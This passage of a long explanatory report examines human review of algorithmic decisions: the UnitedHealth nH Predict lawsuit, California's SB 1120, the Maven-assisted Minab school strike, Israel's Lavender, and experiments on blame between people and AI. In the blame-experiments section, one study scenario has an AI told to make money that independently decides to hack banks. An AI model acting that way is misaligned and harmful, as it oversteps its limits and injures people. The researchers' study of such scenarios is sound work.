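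Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because of *preemption*, the rule that federal law overrides state law. Federal Medicare law governs how these plans decide what to cover, so the plaintiffs couldn't use state law to argue that UnitedHealth's methods were unreasonable or in bad faith. He let the other two claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in a contract, proceed because they rest on documents in which UnitedHealth told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions.

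The court will therefore decide whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would make coverage decisions, not whether those decisions were medically right. The plaintiffs could still lose if doctors made the decisions, even if they made them badly.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted the plaintiffs much of the evidence they wanted. UnitedHealth must hand over documents about the tool's goals, whether it was designed to replace doctors' judgement, and how the company evaluated coordinators and medical directors. It can withhold the source code and underlying data. Without these, the forecast's accuracy is harder to test, but the staff evaluations are more relevant to whether employees were free to depart from the forecast.

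By September 2026, the court had not decided whether nH Predict determined coverage. It had also not certified a class, a step that would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. On 1 September it gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). It also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to the complaint. UnitedHealth wanted to add a "filed-rate" defence, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). This defence generally stops courts from awarding damages that would second-guess a regulator-approved price. It could matter a great deal because the plaintiffs argue that they overpaid for their plans.

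Another insurer, Humana, faces a similar lawsuit in Kentucky. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that Humana also used nH Predict in place of doctors.

### The Senate inquiry

In October 2024, the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how Medicare Advantage insurers handle care after a hospital stay. It found that UnitedHealth denied 10.9% of requests for advance approval of this care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. In its March 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota cited the report as confirming that denials more than doubled after UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

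The timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise. UnitedHealth was already using the tool in 2020, so something else must have changed by 2022, even if it was only how staff used the forecast. The figures also cover refusals before a stay begins, whereas Lokken lost coverage during one. UnitedHealth says its directors never relied on nH Predict to refuse advance approval, and that coordinators have not used it for any part of those reviews since May 2023.

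UnitedHealth also points out that the Senate report covers other software, including a proposed machine-learning tool to flag denials that patients are likely to appeal. That weakens the case against nH Predict in particular but does little for the company's reputation. An insurer could use such a tool to recheck its weakest denials or to identify the patients least likely to appeal.

### California's SB 1120

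California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor or another qualified health professional must decide whether care is medically necessary, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Software used in an insurer's reviews may not rely only on data about groups of patients.

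SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California, because federal Medicare law would likely have preempted it. One of the claims Tunheim dismissed was under California law. In July 2026, the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a state-law challenge to how UnitedHealth markets its Medicare Advantage plans (Hilton, 2026, *Appeals court tosses lawsuit accusing UnitedHealth of misleading seniors*). Neither ruling was about SB 1120, but both suggest that Medicare Advantage patients can't rely on it. Federal rules already require their plans to consider the patient's medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes.

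For plans it covers, SB 1120 clearly forbids a program that issues denials by itself. The law is harder to apply when a doctor approves the program's result without much thought. Potter describes a separate lawsuit alleging that software let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor working at that speed could not consider anyone's medical history, so the practice would appear to break California's rule. To prove this, a regulator would need records of what each doctor opened and for how long. A slower reviewer under pressure to agree with the program would be much harder to catch.

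### When employers measure agreement

Suppose cutting off a patient who still needs care is three times as harmful as paying for an unnecessary week. The threshold formula used for bail then implies that a doctor should deny another week only if the chance that the patient needs it is below 25%. Now suppose the employer penalises any stay longer than forecast, and the doctor counts this penalty as equal to the harm of an unnecessary week. The threshold rises to 50%, so a doctor who thinks there is a 40% chance that the patient needs the week now denies it instead of approving it.

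This pressure is worse than the pressure on a judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model of bail, where the judge faces an extra penalty only if an override turns out to be wrong. A target for agreement also penalises correct overrides, so a doctor can't avoid the penalty through better judgement. The doctor could follow SB 1120's procedure exactly, reading the whole file and making the final decision, and still face the penalty.

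The rule does even less to address pressure on coordinators, because it governs who may deny care, not who refers patients for possible denial. Suppose medical directors wrongly deny one in ten of the patients who still need care. If coordinators refer 100 such patients, ten wrongly lose coverage. If a target leads coordinators to refer 200, 20 do, even though doctors make every decision and are no harsher than before.

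A stronger rule would forbid insurers from evaluating either group on how closely stays match the forecast. Regulators could also have independent doctors review a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. This would provide an error rate, which appeals can't. Comparing denials from before and after an insurer introduced a target would help show whether the target was changing doctors' decisions.

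## Military targeting and the Minab school strike

UnitedHealth's defence is that doctors, not software, decided when to stop paying for care. Armed forces that use targeting software similarly say that a person approves every strike. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces were using the Maven Smart System to help find targets, and Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site.

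### From sensor data to a proposed target

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that uses software to search surveillance data and find targets faster. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes two main components. One is a set of computer vision algorithms, which contractors trained on huge numbers of images and drone videos to pick out objects such as people and vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support tool that combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports in a single display. Google was the Pentagon's first partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role, and Palantir replaced it.

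The route from raw data to a strike varies, but in outline it goes like this:

1. Sensors and intelligence agencies supply images, tracks and reports, along with existing records of military sites.
2. Software detects objects, compares them with what is already on file, and marks places that may be worth attacking.
3. Analysts establish what each place is and who uses it, and other staff check their work.
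4. Planners choose a weapon and estimate how many civilians it could harm, and a military lawyer advises on whether the attack would be legal.
5. A commander approves or rejects the strike.

Software can also help the analysts and planners, so this list doesn't show how much checking people do themselves. Anthropic's language model, Claude, was also part of the process. According to The New York Times (2026), it works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

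Labelling an object as a vehicle is only a prediction, but a recommendation to strike a target also depends on what the target is used for. That information may come from live video if the target is a moving car, but for a building it may come from a record that nobody has checked for years.

### Maven in Syria and Somalia

Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven* first made public Maven's part in an early strike. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Shabibi writes that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Barakat, a survivor, told NPR that he and two friends were going home from work at an olive press. Both friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military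 rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

The algorithm correctly detected a vehicle but could not determine whether the men inside were fighters. With a raid under way about 300 metres away, the commander probably had little time to find out.

Shabibi's analysis focuses mainly on Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase used by US special forces. The monitoring group Airwars published the analysis with The Intercept on 18 November 2026. It reports that civilian harm increased after the US introduced AI to its targeting, and it found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

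The second finding is easier to defend than any claim that Maven caused the increase. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted, so outsiders can compare strikes before and after it arrived but can't tell which ones used it. The Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have raised civilian deaths even without Maven. Albright could compare Kentucky defendants who got a recommendation with others who didn't, but a similar test here would need a campaign fought under the same rules without Maven.

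### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. Orenstein (2026) writes in *When Intelligence Fails* that three missiles struck the compound in rapid succession while between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Video and satellite images analysed by the investigative group Bellingcat show that a US Tomahawk missile hit the area, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).

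The school building had once been part of the military compound. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area has been visible on Google Earth since 2017, so the public could see signs of a school nine years before the strike.

Estimates of the number killed range from 156 to 182. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives one of the higher figures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites Iranian state media for its figure. A group of UN human rights experts gave a figure in a July letter to Washington, published by the UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2026). The lowest figure, 156, comes from Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a commentary on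 a separate UN fact-finding mission. Airwars (2026) counted the victims itself by identifying them by name and reconstructing their family trees.

| Who gives the figure | People killed |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 (168 children and 14 adults) |
| The Intercept | At least 175 |
| UN human rights experts, July letter | At least 168 |
| Orenstein | At least 165 |
| Airwars | At least 157 |
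| Opinio Juris | At least 156 |

All but the first are minimums, so they don't strictly contradict one another. Airwars' figure is probably the best supported because of how it was compiled, though such a count can leave out people whose names never became public. The figure of about 120 in some reports covers only the children.

### An unpublished review

The US government has not given a full public account of the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 10 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. The next day, news outlets reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible. By June, according to Airwars, the government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base.

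The Pentagon opened a formal investigation under Army Regulation 15-6, which Lawfare describes as a fact-finding inquiry ordered by a commander. A general from outside the chain of command of those involved led the investigation. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, received the findings in April. An official quoted by KEYT, a Californian television station, attributed the delay in releasing them to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The Associated Press (2026) reported on 2 July that the administration had neither accepted blame directly nor released the findings, although the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit.

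The review was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so the public knows its contents only through people who spoke to journalists. Bloomberg's account, the most detailed, cites officials involved in the review who said that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI all contributed. The commentator Erfan (2026) summarises Bloomberg's account in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. That headline goes too far, because the officials named AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon itself has published nothing.

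The New Arab reports that three sources told CNN the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff repeatedly ignored them for "expediency". This matters a great deal for blame. If both news organisations are right, people followed a software recommendation of the site and disregarded warnings in the software that the information behind such recommendations was old.

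Ignoring a program's warnings to save time would look more like a decision about priorities than a simple case of automation bias, because an analyst who trusts a program too much would presumably trust its warnings too. More training in the limits of AI would do little to change that decision.

### Why nobody corrected the record

The causes in Bloomberg's account explain different parts of the error. Old intelligence explains why the military thought the building was part of a base. If the school had been separate from the base since 2016 and the staffing cuts were recent, the cuts and the reliance on AI explain at most why nobody caught the mistake before the strike.

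The New York Times offers a reason for the neglect. Officials believed that the Minab site was a naval base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. Few analysts cared about the site in peacetime, but it became a target when the war began because Trump had made the navy a top priority.

The Public's Radio's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* reports that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent the accidental targeting of civilians. Erfan writes that the administration had gutted the office that did this work. A fully staffed office might have noticed the school, but only if it had examined this site among thousands. The cuts would be a more convincing explanation for the strike if there were evidence that such an office had caught similar errors elsewhere.

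Overreliance on AI could mean at least two things here. Analysts may have assumed that Maven had checked the record when it had only retrieved it, or commanders may have approved longer target lists because Maven let a small staff produce them. In the second case, even analysts who fully understood the software could have lacked the time to check its results.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More AI could be a reasonable response even though the failure was partly attributed to AI, since a program that compared each old record with a recent satellite image could well have flagged a playground. But a second program that drew on the same database would probably repeat the first one's mistake, and the matching results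 could make people more confident in the error.

### Whether a human made the final call

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, said at a conference in October 2026 that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He is probably right, since US procedures put a commander in charge of approving strikes, but EconoTimes notes that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role unresolved. Even if he is right, we still don't know what the person who made the decision knew.

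Suppose the commander had a file with the right coordinates, the label "IRGC naval base" and a satellite image from 2014. Everything in it would have looked consistent. Studying it for an hour would have been no better than studying it for a minute, because the error was in the file. To reject the target, the commander needed to know at least one of these things:

- how long ago anyone had confirmed what the building was for
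- that the platform had issued a warning about the record
- what a recent image showed

A commander who could see the warning had a real chance to stop the strike. If staff had already dismissed it and left it out of the file, the commander's approval was close to a formality. The public evidence doesn't show which happened.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. The first day's rate, about one strike every 86 seconds, is how quickly the forces attacked, not how quickly people approved the targets, so it doesn't show that careful review was impossible. There would have been time to check the school beforehand, because it was a fixed building hit on the first morning of a war whose start date Washington had helped to choose.

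If rechecking a target against new imagery takes four hours, 1,000 targets would take 4,000 hours. Eleven analysts working 12-hour days could finish in about a month, or in four days if each check took half an hour. These figures are invented, and some targets would need much more work, but they suggest that the limit was staff and priorities rather than the speed of war. Rechecking the later targets would have been harder, because about 400 new ones a day, at half an hour each, would keep 17 analysts busy on 12-hour shifts for as long as the campaign lasted.

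The software's purpose may have made such checks less likely. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer who delays a strike to recheck the target slows the campaign, and superiors can see the delay. A mistaken strike is far worse, but the military may take months to say who was at fault, if it ever does. Staff therefore have a reason to let doubtful targets through, much as an insurer's coordinators have a reason to resist extra days when they have to meet a goal for short stays.

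### Lavender and the twenty-second check

An earlier dispute in Israel was also about how much a human reviewer does. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner *Local Call* that the Israeli military had used a program called Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the program had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 people, and that the military knew it was wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

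At a 10% error rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who didn't belong on it. Checking the target's sex could catch women listed by mistake, but not men. Giving the officer two minutes instead of 20 seconds would make little difference unless he also looked for evidence that the target was a militant.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom soldiers could attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the requirements of international law. That requirement is a rule, whereas the officers were describing what they did, so both accounts could be partly true. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders could not inspect the records that would show how long reviews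 lasted and how often analysts rejected a name.

According to the officers, the program used in Gaza produced a new judgement about each person, and people barely checked it. In Minab, people had made the judgement about the building years earlier, when it was correct. The software put that judgement back into use without anyone confirming that it was still true.

### The duty to verify

The law of war is the same whether a human or a machine proposed the target. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but customary international law imposes a similar duty on all states. "Feasible" means practically possible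 in the circumstances, including military needs. Commanders are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows that the US failed to take all feasible precautions. Orenstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), goes further and argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence is itself a breach of Article 57, at least where the attacker can observe the site.

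The best defense of the military is that no country can keep thousands of records permanently up to date, and that a wall and a playground are easier to notice once you know to look for them. That defense would be stronger if the target had appeared suddenly, but the signs had been visible for years. If CNN's sources are right, the military's own platform had also identified the problem and indicated that a check was needed, which makes it hard to argue that a check was not feasible.

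A state can violate international humanitarian law through carelessness, but a war crime requires a guilty state of mind in some individual, so breaking the duty to verify is not automatically a war crime. Amann and Dannenbaum discuss the strike in two papers. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether it violated international humanitarian law, and *The United States' Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026) examines US accountability.

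In September 2026, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) explains that the mission attributed the attack to a reckless failure to verify the target. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than proof in a criminal trial. The mission also noted that Washington had not replied to its requests for information.

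Even some critics of the war doubt the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and says that the US, Israel and Iran all undoubtedly committed war crimes, but it finds the mission's analysis unconvincing. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case. One difficulty with the charge is that an indiscriminate attack usually means one that isn't aimed at a specific military target. If the attackers sincerely believed that the building was a naval base, they were aiming at what they thought was a military target. The charge then depends on whether they knew there was a serious risk that they were wrong and went ahead anyway. Evidence about the ignored warnings could be decisive, and it is probably in the Pentagon's unpublished review.

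### Commander, analyst, company or state

**The commander** had the power to stop the strike and a duty to verify the target. Approving the target after seeing the warning would be hard to defend, but a commander whose file contained no warning could reasonably claim to have relied on staff. It is also difficult to hold superiors further up criminally responsible for failing to control their subordinates, because that form of responsibility generally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime.

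The analysts may have dismissed the warnings, but they didn't set the pace of the campaign or decide how many people would check targets. If the Pentagon punished only one junior analyst, it would come close to making that person a moral crumple zone. The leaked findings suggest instead that failures built up over years across several offices. That is a fairer description of what seems to have happened, but it also makes it easy for everyone involved to say that someone else made the decisive mistake.

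**The software maker** can say that the military supplied the bad record and, if the alerts were in its product, that the product worked. But somebody designed the platform so that staff could ignore an alert and still send the target forward, and it isn't publicly known whether that was Palantir or the Pentagon. Allegheny County made call workers get a supervisor's approval before they dismissed a flagged report of child abuse. A targeting platform could likewise block any target with an old record until a named officer confirmed it. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) questions comparisons between military AI and self-driving cars, pointing out that regulators and courts give companies outside the military a reason to get such design choices right. US law gives military contractors strong defences against lawsuits over combat.

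**The state** is the easiest to hold responsible in principle. Under international law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation when they break the rules, even if no soldier is guilty of a crime. Minab therefore needn't leave a responsibility gap, but it has left an accountability gap because nobody has been able to make the United States explain itself. The UN mission could ask questions but not compel answers, and American law largely bars foreign victims from suing the government over combat operations. Amnesty International's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* calls for full reparation to the families and a public investigation that covers how the military may have used AI at each step. Congress could demand the Pentagon's review without waiting for a court, and the platform's records should show who saw the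 warnings and who sent the target forward.

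## Experiments on blame when a person and a machine share a decision

The Minab strike reveals little about how people divide blame between a person and a program, because the public doesn't know who or what made the decisive mistake. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing a mistake and describing it to every participant. They tell some participants that the person worked with an AI and others that the person worked with another human, then ask who was responsible. The mock-jury studies of radiologists lacked this comparison.

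Some of these experiments measure *felt responsibility*, which is how responsible a person feels for a decision. Others measure *assigned blame*, which is how much other people blame that person for it. The two can differ. A doctor might feel that the software made the decision while the patient's family blames only the doctor.

### A lending team with an AI member

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 English-speaking adults. Participants read about a person who processed loan applications in a two-member team with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation then found that the team had made an error, but the story did not show which member had caused it.

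Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 put all of it on the human member and 50 was an even split. Some imagined being the human member, while others judged somebody else.

| Error | Participants | Who was judged | Score with AI | Score with human colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Falsified client finances | 602, shared with next row | Another employee | 64.6 | 51.4 |
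| Wrong file numbers | | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Loans too large to repay | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discrimination | 601, shared with next row | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| Discrimination | | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human member's score was 7 to 13 points higher when working with an AI than with a colleague. The researchers call this effect *AI-induced human responsibility*. It was about as large for a filing error as for falsified finances. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and the first result was fairly weak (*p* = 0.036), but the effect appeared in all four experiments and was stronger in the later ones.

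Participants accepted only somewhat more responsibility when they imagined working with an AI rather than a colleague. They assigned slightly more than half of the responsibility to a colleague, but with an AI they split it more evenly or took somewhat more than half themselves. Observers still assigned about a third of the responsibility to the AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues argue that participants should have split responsibility evenly between the person and the AI, since they had no evidence against either. This argument holds only if an AI can bear responsibility. If Porter and colleagues are right that software can't be morally responsible, participants were wrong to give the AI any moral responsibility.

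A slider also measures only how people divide responsibility, not how much blame they feel is due in total. Suppose people assign 100 units of blame to a team of two humans and split it evenly, 50 each. If they assign only 70 units to a team of one human and one AI, and put 65% of it on the human, that person gets 45.5 units. The human's share is larger than in the all-human team, even though the amount of blame is smaller.

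### Why the person gets the larger share

The researchers' explanation is that people see an AI as having little *autonomy*, or freedom to choose what it does. An AI works within limits that people set, so participants assume the human was the one who could have questioned or rejected a bad decision. In the second experiment, participants rated autonomy on a similar slider. The human scored about 71 when paired with an AI and 53 when paired with a colleague.

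In that experiment, perceived autonomy statistically accounted for only about 5 points of the 12-point difference in assigned responsibility. Participants also rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so those who had just blamed the human may have described the human as freer in order to be consistent.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make participants feel their own worth was threatened. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but this did not explain how they divided responsibility. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* reports that people blame an AI more when they think it has a mind. In one of its experiments, some participants read about an AI called Tony who liked playing the guitar and could "make intentional decisions". The two papers' results may be compatible, because an AI that makes intentional decisions sounds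 as if it has autonomy as well as a mind.

Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, ran a more direct test by varying what the AI did. They gave each of 300 adults one of three versions of a legal decision that underweighted mitigating information. Participants rated the responsibility of the human reviewer and the AI separately, from 1 to 7.

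| The AI's role | Human's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Made a recommendation that the human could reject | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis, while the human looked for obvious procedural errors | 3.87 | 4.76 |

In the last version, participants held the AI more responsible than the human. This counts against the idea that people always blame whoever formally approved the decision. But Liu and Li changed the AI's work, the human's authority and the human's chance to intervene all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. Participants also knew exactly how little the reviewer had done, whereas the parties in the UnitedHealth lawsuit dispute how much the human reviewers did.

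*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment with two versions. In one, a human told an AI to make money, and the AI independently decided to do it by hacking banks. In the other, the AI gave the instruction and the human decided to hack. Participants put more blame on the party that did the hacking in both versions, which suggests that people don't always blame the human more and that blame also depends on what each party chose to do.

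### Paying to punish a selfish choice

Answering a question about responsibility costs nothing. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, therefore gave people the chance to punish someone at their own expense. The experiment had three stages:

1. Human volunteers and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, wrote advice in favour of a selfish choice and a generous one.
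2. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some read advice first. Each 100 points was worth £4.
3. A representative sample of 633 Americans judged the choices. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own 70 points, and every point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

The evaluators in the last stage knew what the advice had recommended and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they did not read it. On average, they spent this many points to punish a selfish choice:

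| Advice received | From AI | From a human |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Participants spent 5.41 points on punishing a selfish decision-maker who had received no advice. Following selfish advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring generous advice raised it by about an eighth. The experiment directly measured how much cover from blame advice provides, which researchers could only infer from the behaviour of Kentucky's judges. Advice from an AI gave as much cover as advice from a human.

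Evaluators punished generous people slightly more if they had gone against selfish advice from a human (2.24 points, compared with 1.92 without advice). People seem to face a small penalty for rejecting advice even when doing so benefits someone else. The radiologists who rejected a correct AI flag faced a similar penalty, though they had also missed something the AI had found.

Evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser, on a scale where 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, they assigned 37.8 to human advisers and 35.7 to the AI. They therefore judged people who followed a human slightly less responsible than people who followed an AI, as Nyilasy and colleagues would predict. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = 0.036).

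The 2-point gap is tiny compared with the spread of individual scores, which typically varied by about 26 points around the average. All 633 evaluators judged both kinds of adviser, and a sample that size can reveal very small differences, so detecting the gap doesn't make it important. Leib and colleagues also describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

Evaluators held the two groups differently responsible but punished them equally, which may be because the difference in responsibility was too small to have a detectable effect on punishment. Among people who acted selfishly after human advice, those who had followed the advice scored about 22 points higher on adviser responsibility than those who had defied it, and evaluators spent 1.86 fewer points on punishing them. As a rough calculation, a 2-point gap in responsibility would at that rate change the punishment by about 0.17 points.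 The experiment could not reliably detect a change that small, because its margin of error was about 0.3 points either way. Such a change would cost the decision-maker about 2 pence.

Leib and colleagues suggest other reasons too. Evaluators may not have thought the difference was worth paying for. The responsibility question also made them compare the decision-maker with the adviser, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker.

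### Advice compared with no advice

Research from MIT seems to point the other way. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) describes scenarios in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which a person made a decision that looked racially biased. Participants held that person less responsible if an AI had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields. MIT's summary gives no figures for the size of the effect.

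The experiments seem to conflict mostly because they made different comparisons. The MIT researchers found that AI input lowered a person's responsibility about as much as advice from a human did. Leib and colleagues found the same pattern in punishment. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test a person working alone, so their results can't show whether adding an AI raises or lowers the person's responsibility. A person could be less responsible with an AI than alone, but still more responsible than with a human colleague.

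The remaining, smaller disagreement is that replacing a human with an AI made a difference of about 10 points in the lending experiments but only 2 in the punishment experiment. This is probably because evaluators in the punishment experiment knew who had made the choice. In the lending stories, nobody knew who had caused the error, so participants had to guess and relied more on their assumptions about AI. If that is right, the punishment experiment is the better guide to cases where a judge or doctor signs a decision after seeing a recommendation, while the lending experiments are closer to cases where an organisation can't trace where an error began.

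Calling a system "AI" may also affect how people assign blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared warning systems in cars and found that people divided responsibility between the driver and the system if it used AI, but not if it was purely mechanical, even though they regarded both systems as mere tools. People might therefore blame a simple points checklist like Kentucky's less than a system that its seller advertises as AI.

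### Judging yourself and judging someone else

Another possible way to reconcile the results is that people excuse themselves by pointing to the AI, while onlookers hold them responsible. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, found some support for this in three experiments with 1,259 people. In one, participants imagined that either they or a person called Riley had $10 to share with a stranger and kept $8. Beforehand, an AI adviser called Delphi had described the split as either ethical or unethical.

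Participants rated the choice from −50, the worst, to 50, the best. When the AI, Delphi, had approved the choice, they had an excuse and were easier on themselves than on Riley, giving themselves −11.6 and Riley −20.8. When Delphi had disapproved, they were harsher on themselves, giving themselves −18.2 and Riley −12.9.

But this experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show that an AI is a better excuse than a person. The last lending experiment suggests that it isn't. When the teammate was an AI, participants assigned themselves about 8 points less responsibility than they assigned another employee. When the teammate was a colleague, the difference was about 10 points. Leib and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people felt they shared responsibility equally with human and AI advisers.

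The difference between felt responsibility and assigned blame therefore explains why people judge themselves more gently than others do, but it does little to explain why the main experiments disagree. In the lending stories, replacing a colleague with an AI raised the human's share by about the same amount whether participants judged themselves or someone else. The MIT participants were judging other people.

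Imagining that you made a decision is also a weak substitute for making one. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had 165 people in Russia answer moral dilemmas themselves. Some first heard answers that went against common moral views, either from a group of actors or from what they believed was an AI. An AI that gave reasons swayed them about as much as the group did, and much more than an AI that gave only brief answers.

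People who heard the group often agreed aloud but wrote something else in private. This happened with 56% of their spoken answers, compared with 2.6% for people who heard the AI that gave reasons. Some people who had heard the AI's reasons still considered the decision their own, and one told an interviewer, "I felt that the authorship was mine". The researchers used interviews only as illustrations, so the interviews can't show how common this feeling was, but they suggest that an AI can strongly influence someone without making them feel any less responsible.

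### What explanations change

In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI's recommendation is wrong. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000, and let them change their answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. About half also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. The researchers had altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, people abandoned one correct answer to follow the AI and corrected 0.6 wrong ones.

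Seeing explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer. The researchers then estimated how this sense of clarity was related to abandoning correct answers. A negative number means fewer such mistakes:

| Route | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Directly | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.217 |
| **Total** | **+0.173** |

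Overall, people who found the AI's reasoning clearer made more of these mistakes, because they also trusted the AI more and assigned it more of the responsibility for the outcome. Among people with the same level of trust and the same view of the AI's responsibility, those who found its reasoning clearer made fewer.

The evidence that explanations caused the shift in responsibility is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers randomly chose who saw explanations, but not who found the AI clear. People who saw explanations assigned the AI only slightly more responsibility, and with 200 participants that difference could easily be chance. Participants also answered the questions about responsibility after judging all twelve cars. Someone who had followed the AI several times could accurately say that it had contributed to the result, so following the AI may have changed people's views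 of responsibility, rather than those views leading them to follow it.

Explanations don't seem to affect onlookers in the same way. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people. Whether an AI was explainable made no difference to how much participants blamed the AI, its developers or its users. An explanation might therefore make a caseworker feel less responsible for a decision without making anyone else blame the caseworker less.

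Matschak and colleagues propose several safeguards but did not test them. One is to make users record their own judgement before they see the AI's explanation, as a radiologist might read a scan before seeing the software's marks. Another is to make users justify changing their minds to follow the AI's advice. Kentucky and Allegheny County instead required people to justify departing from the tool.

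### Small stakes and missing companies

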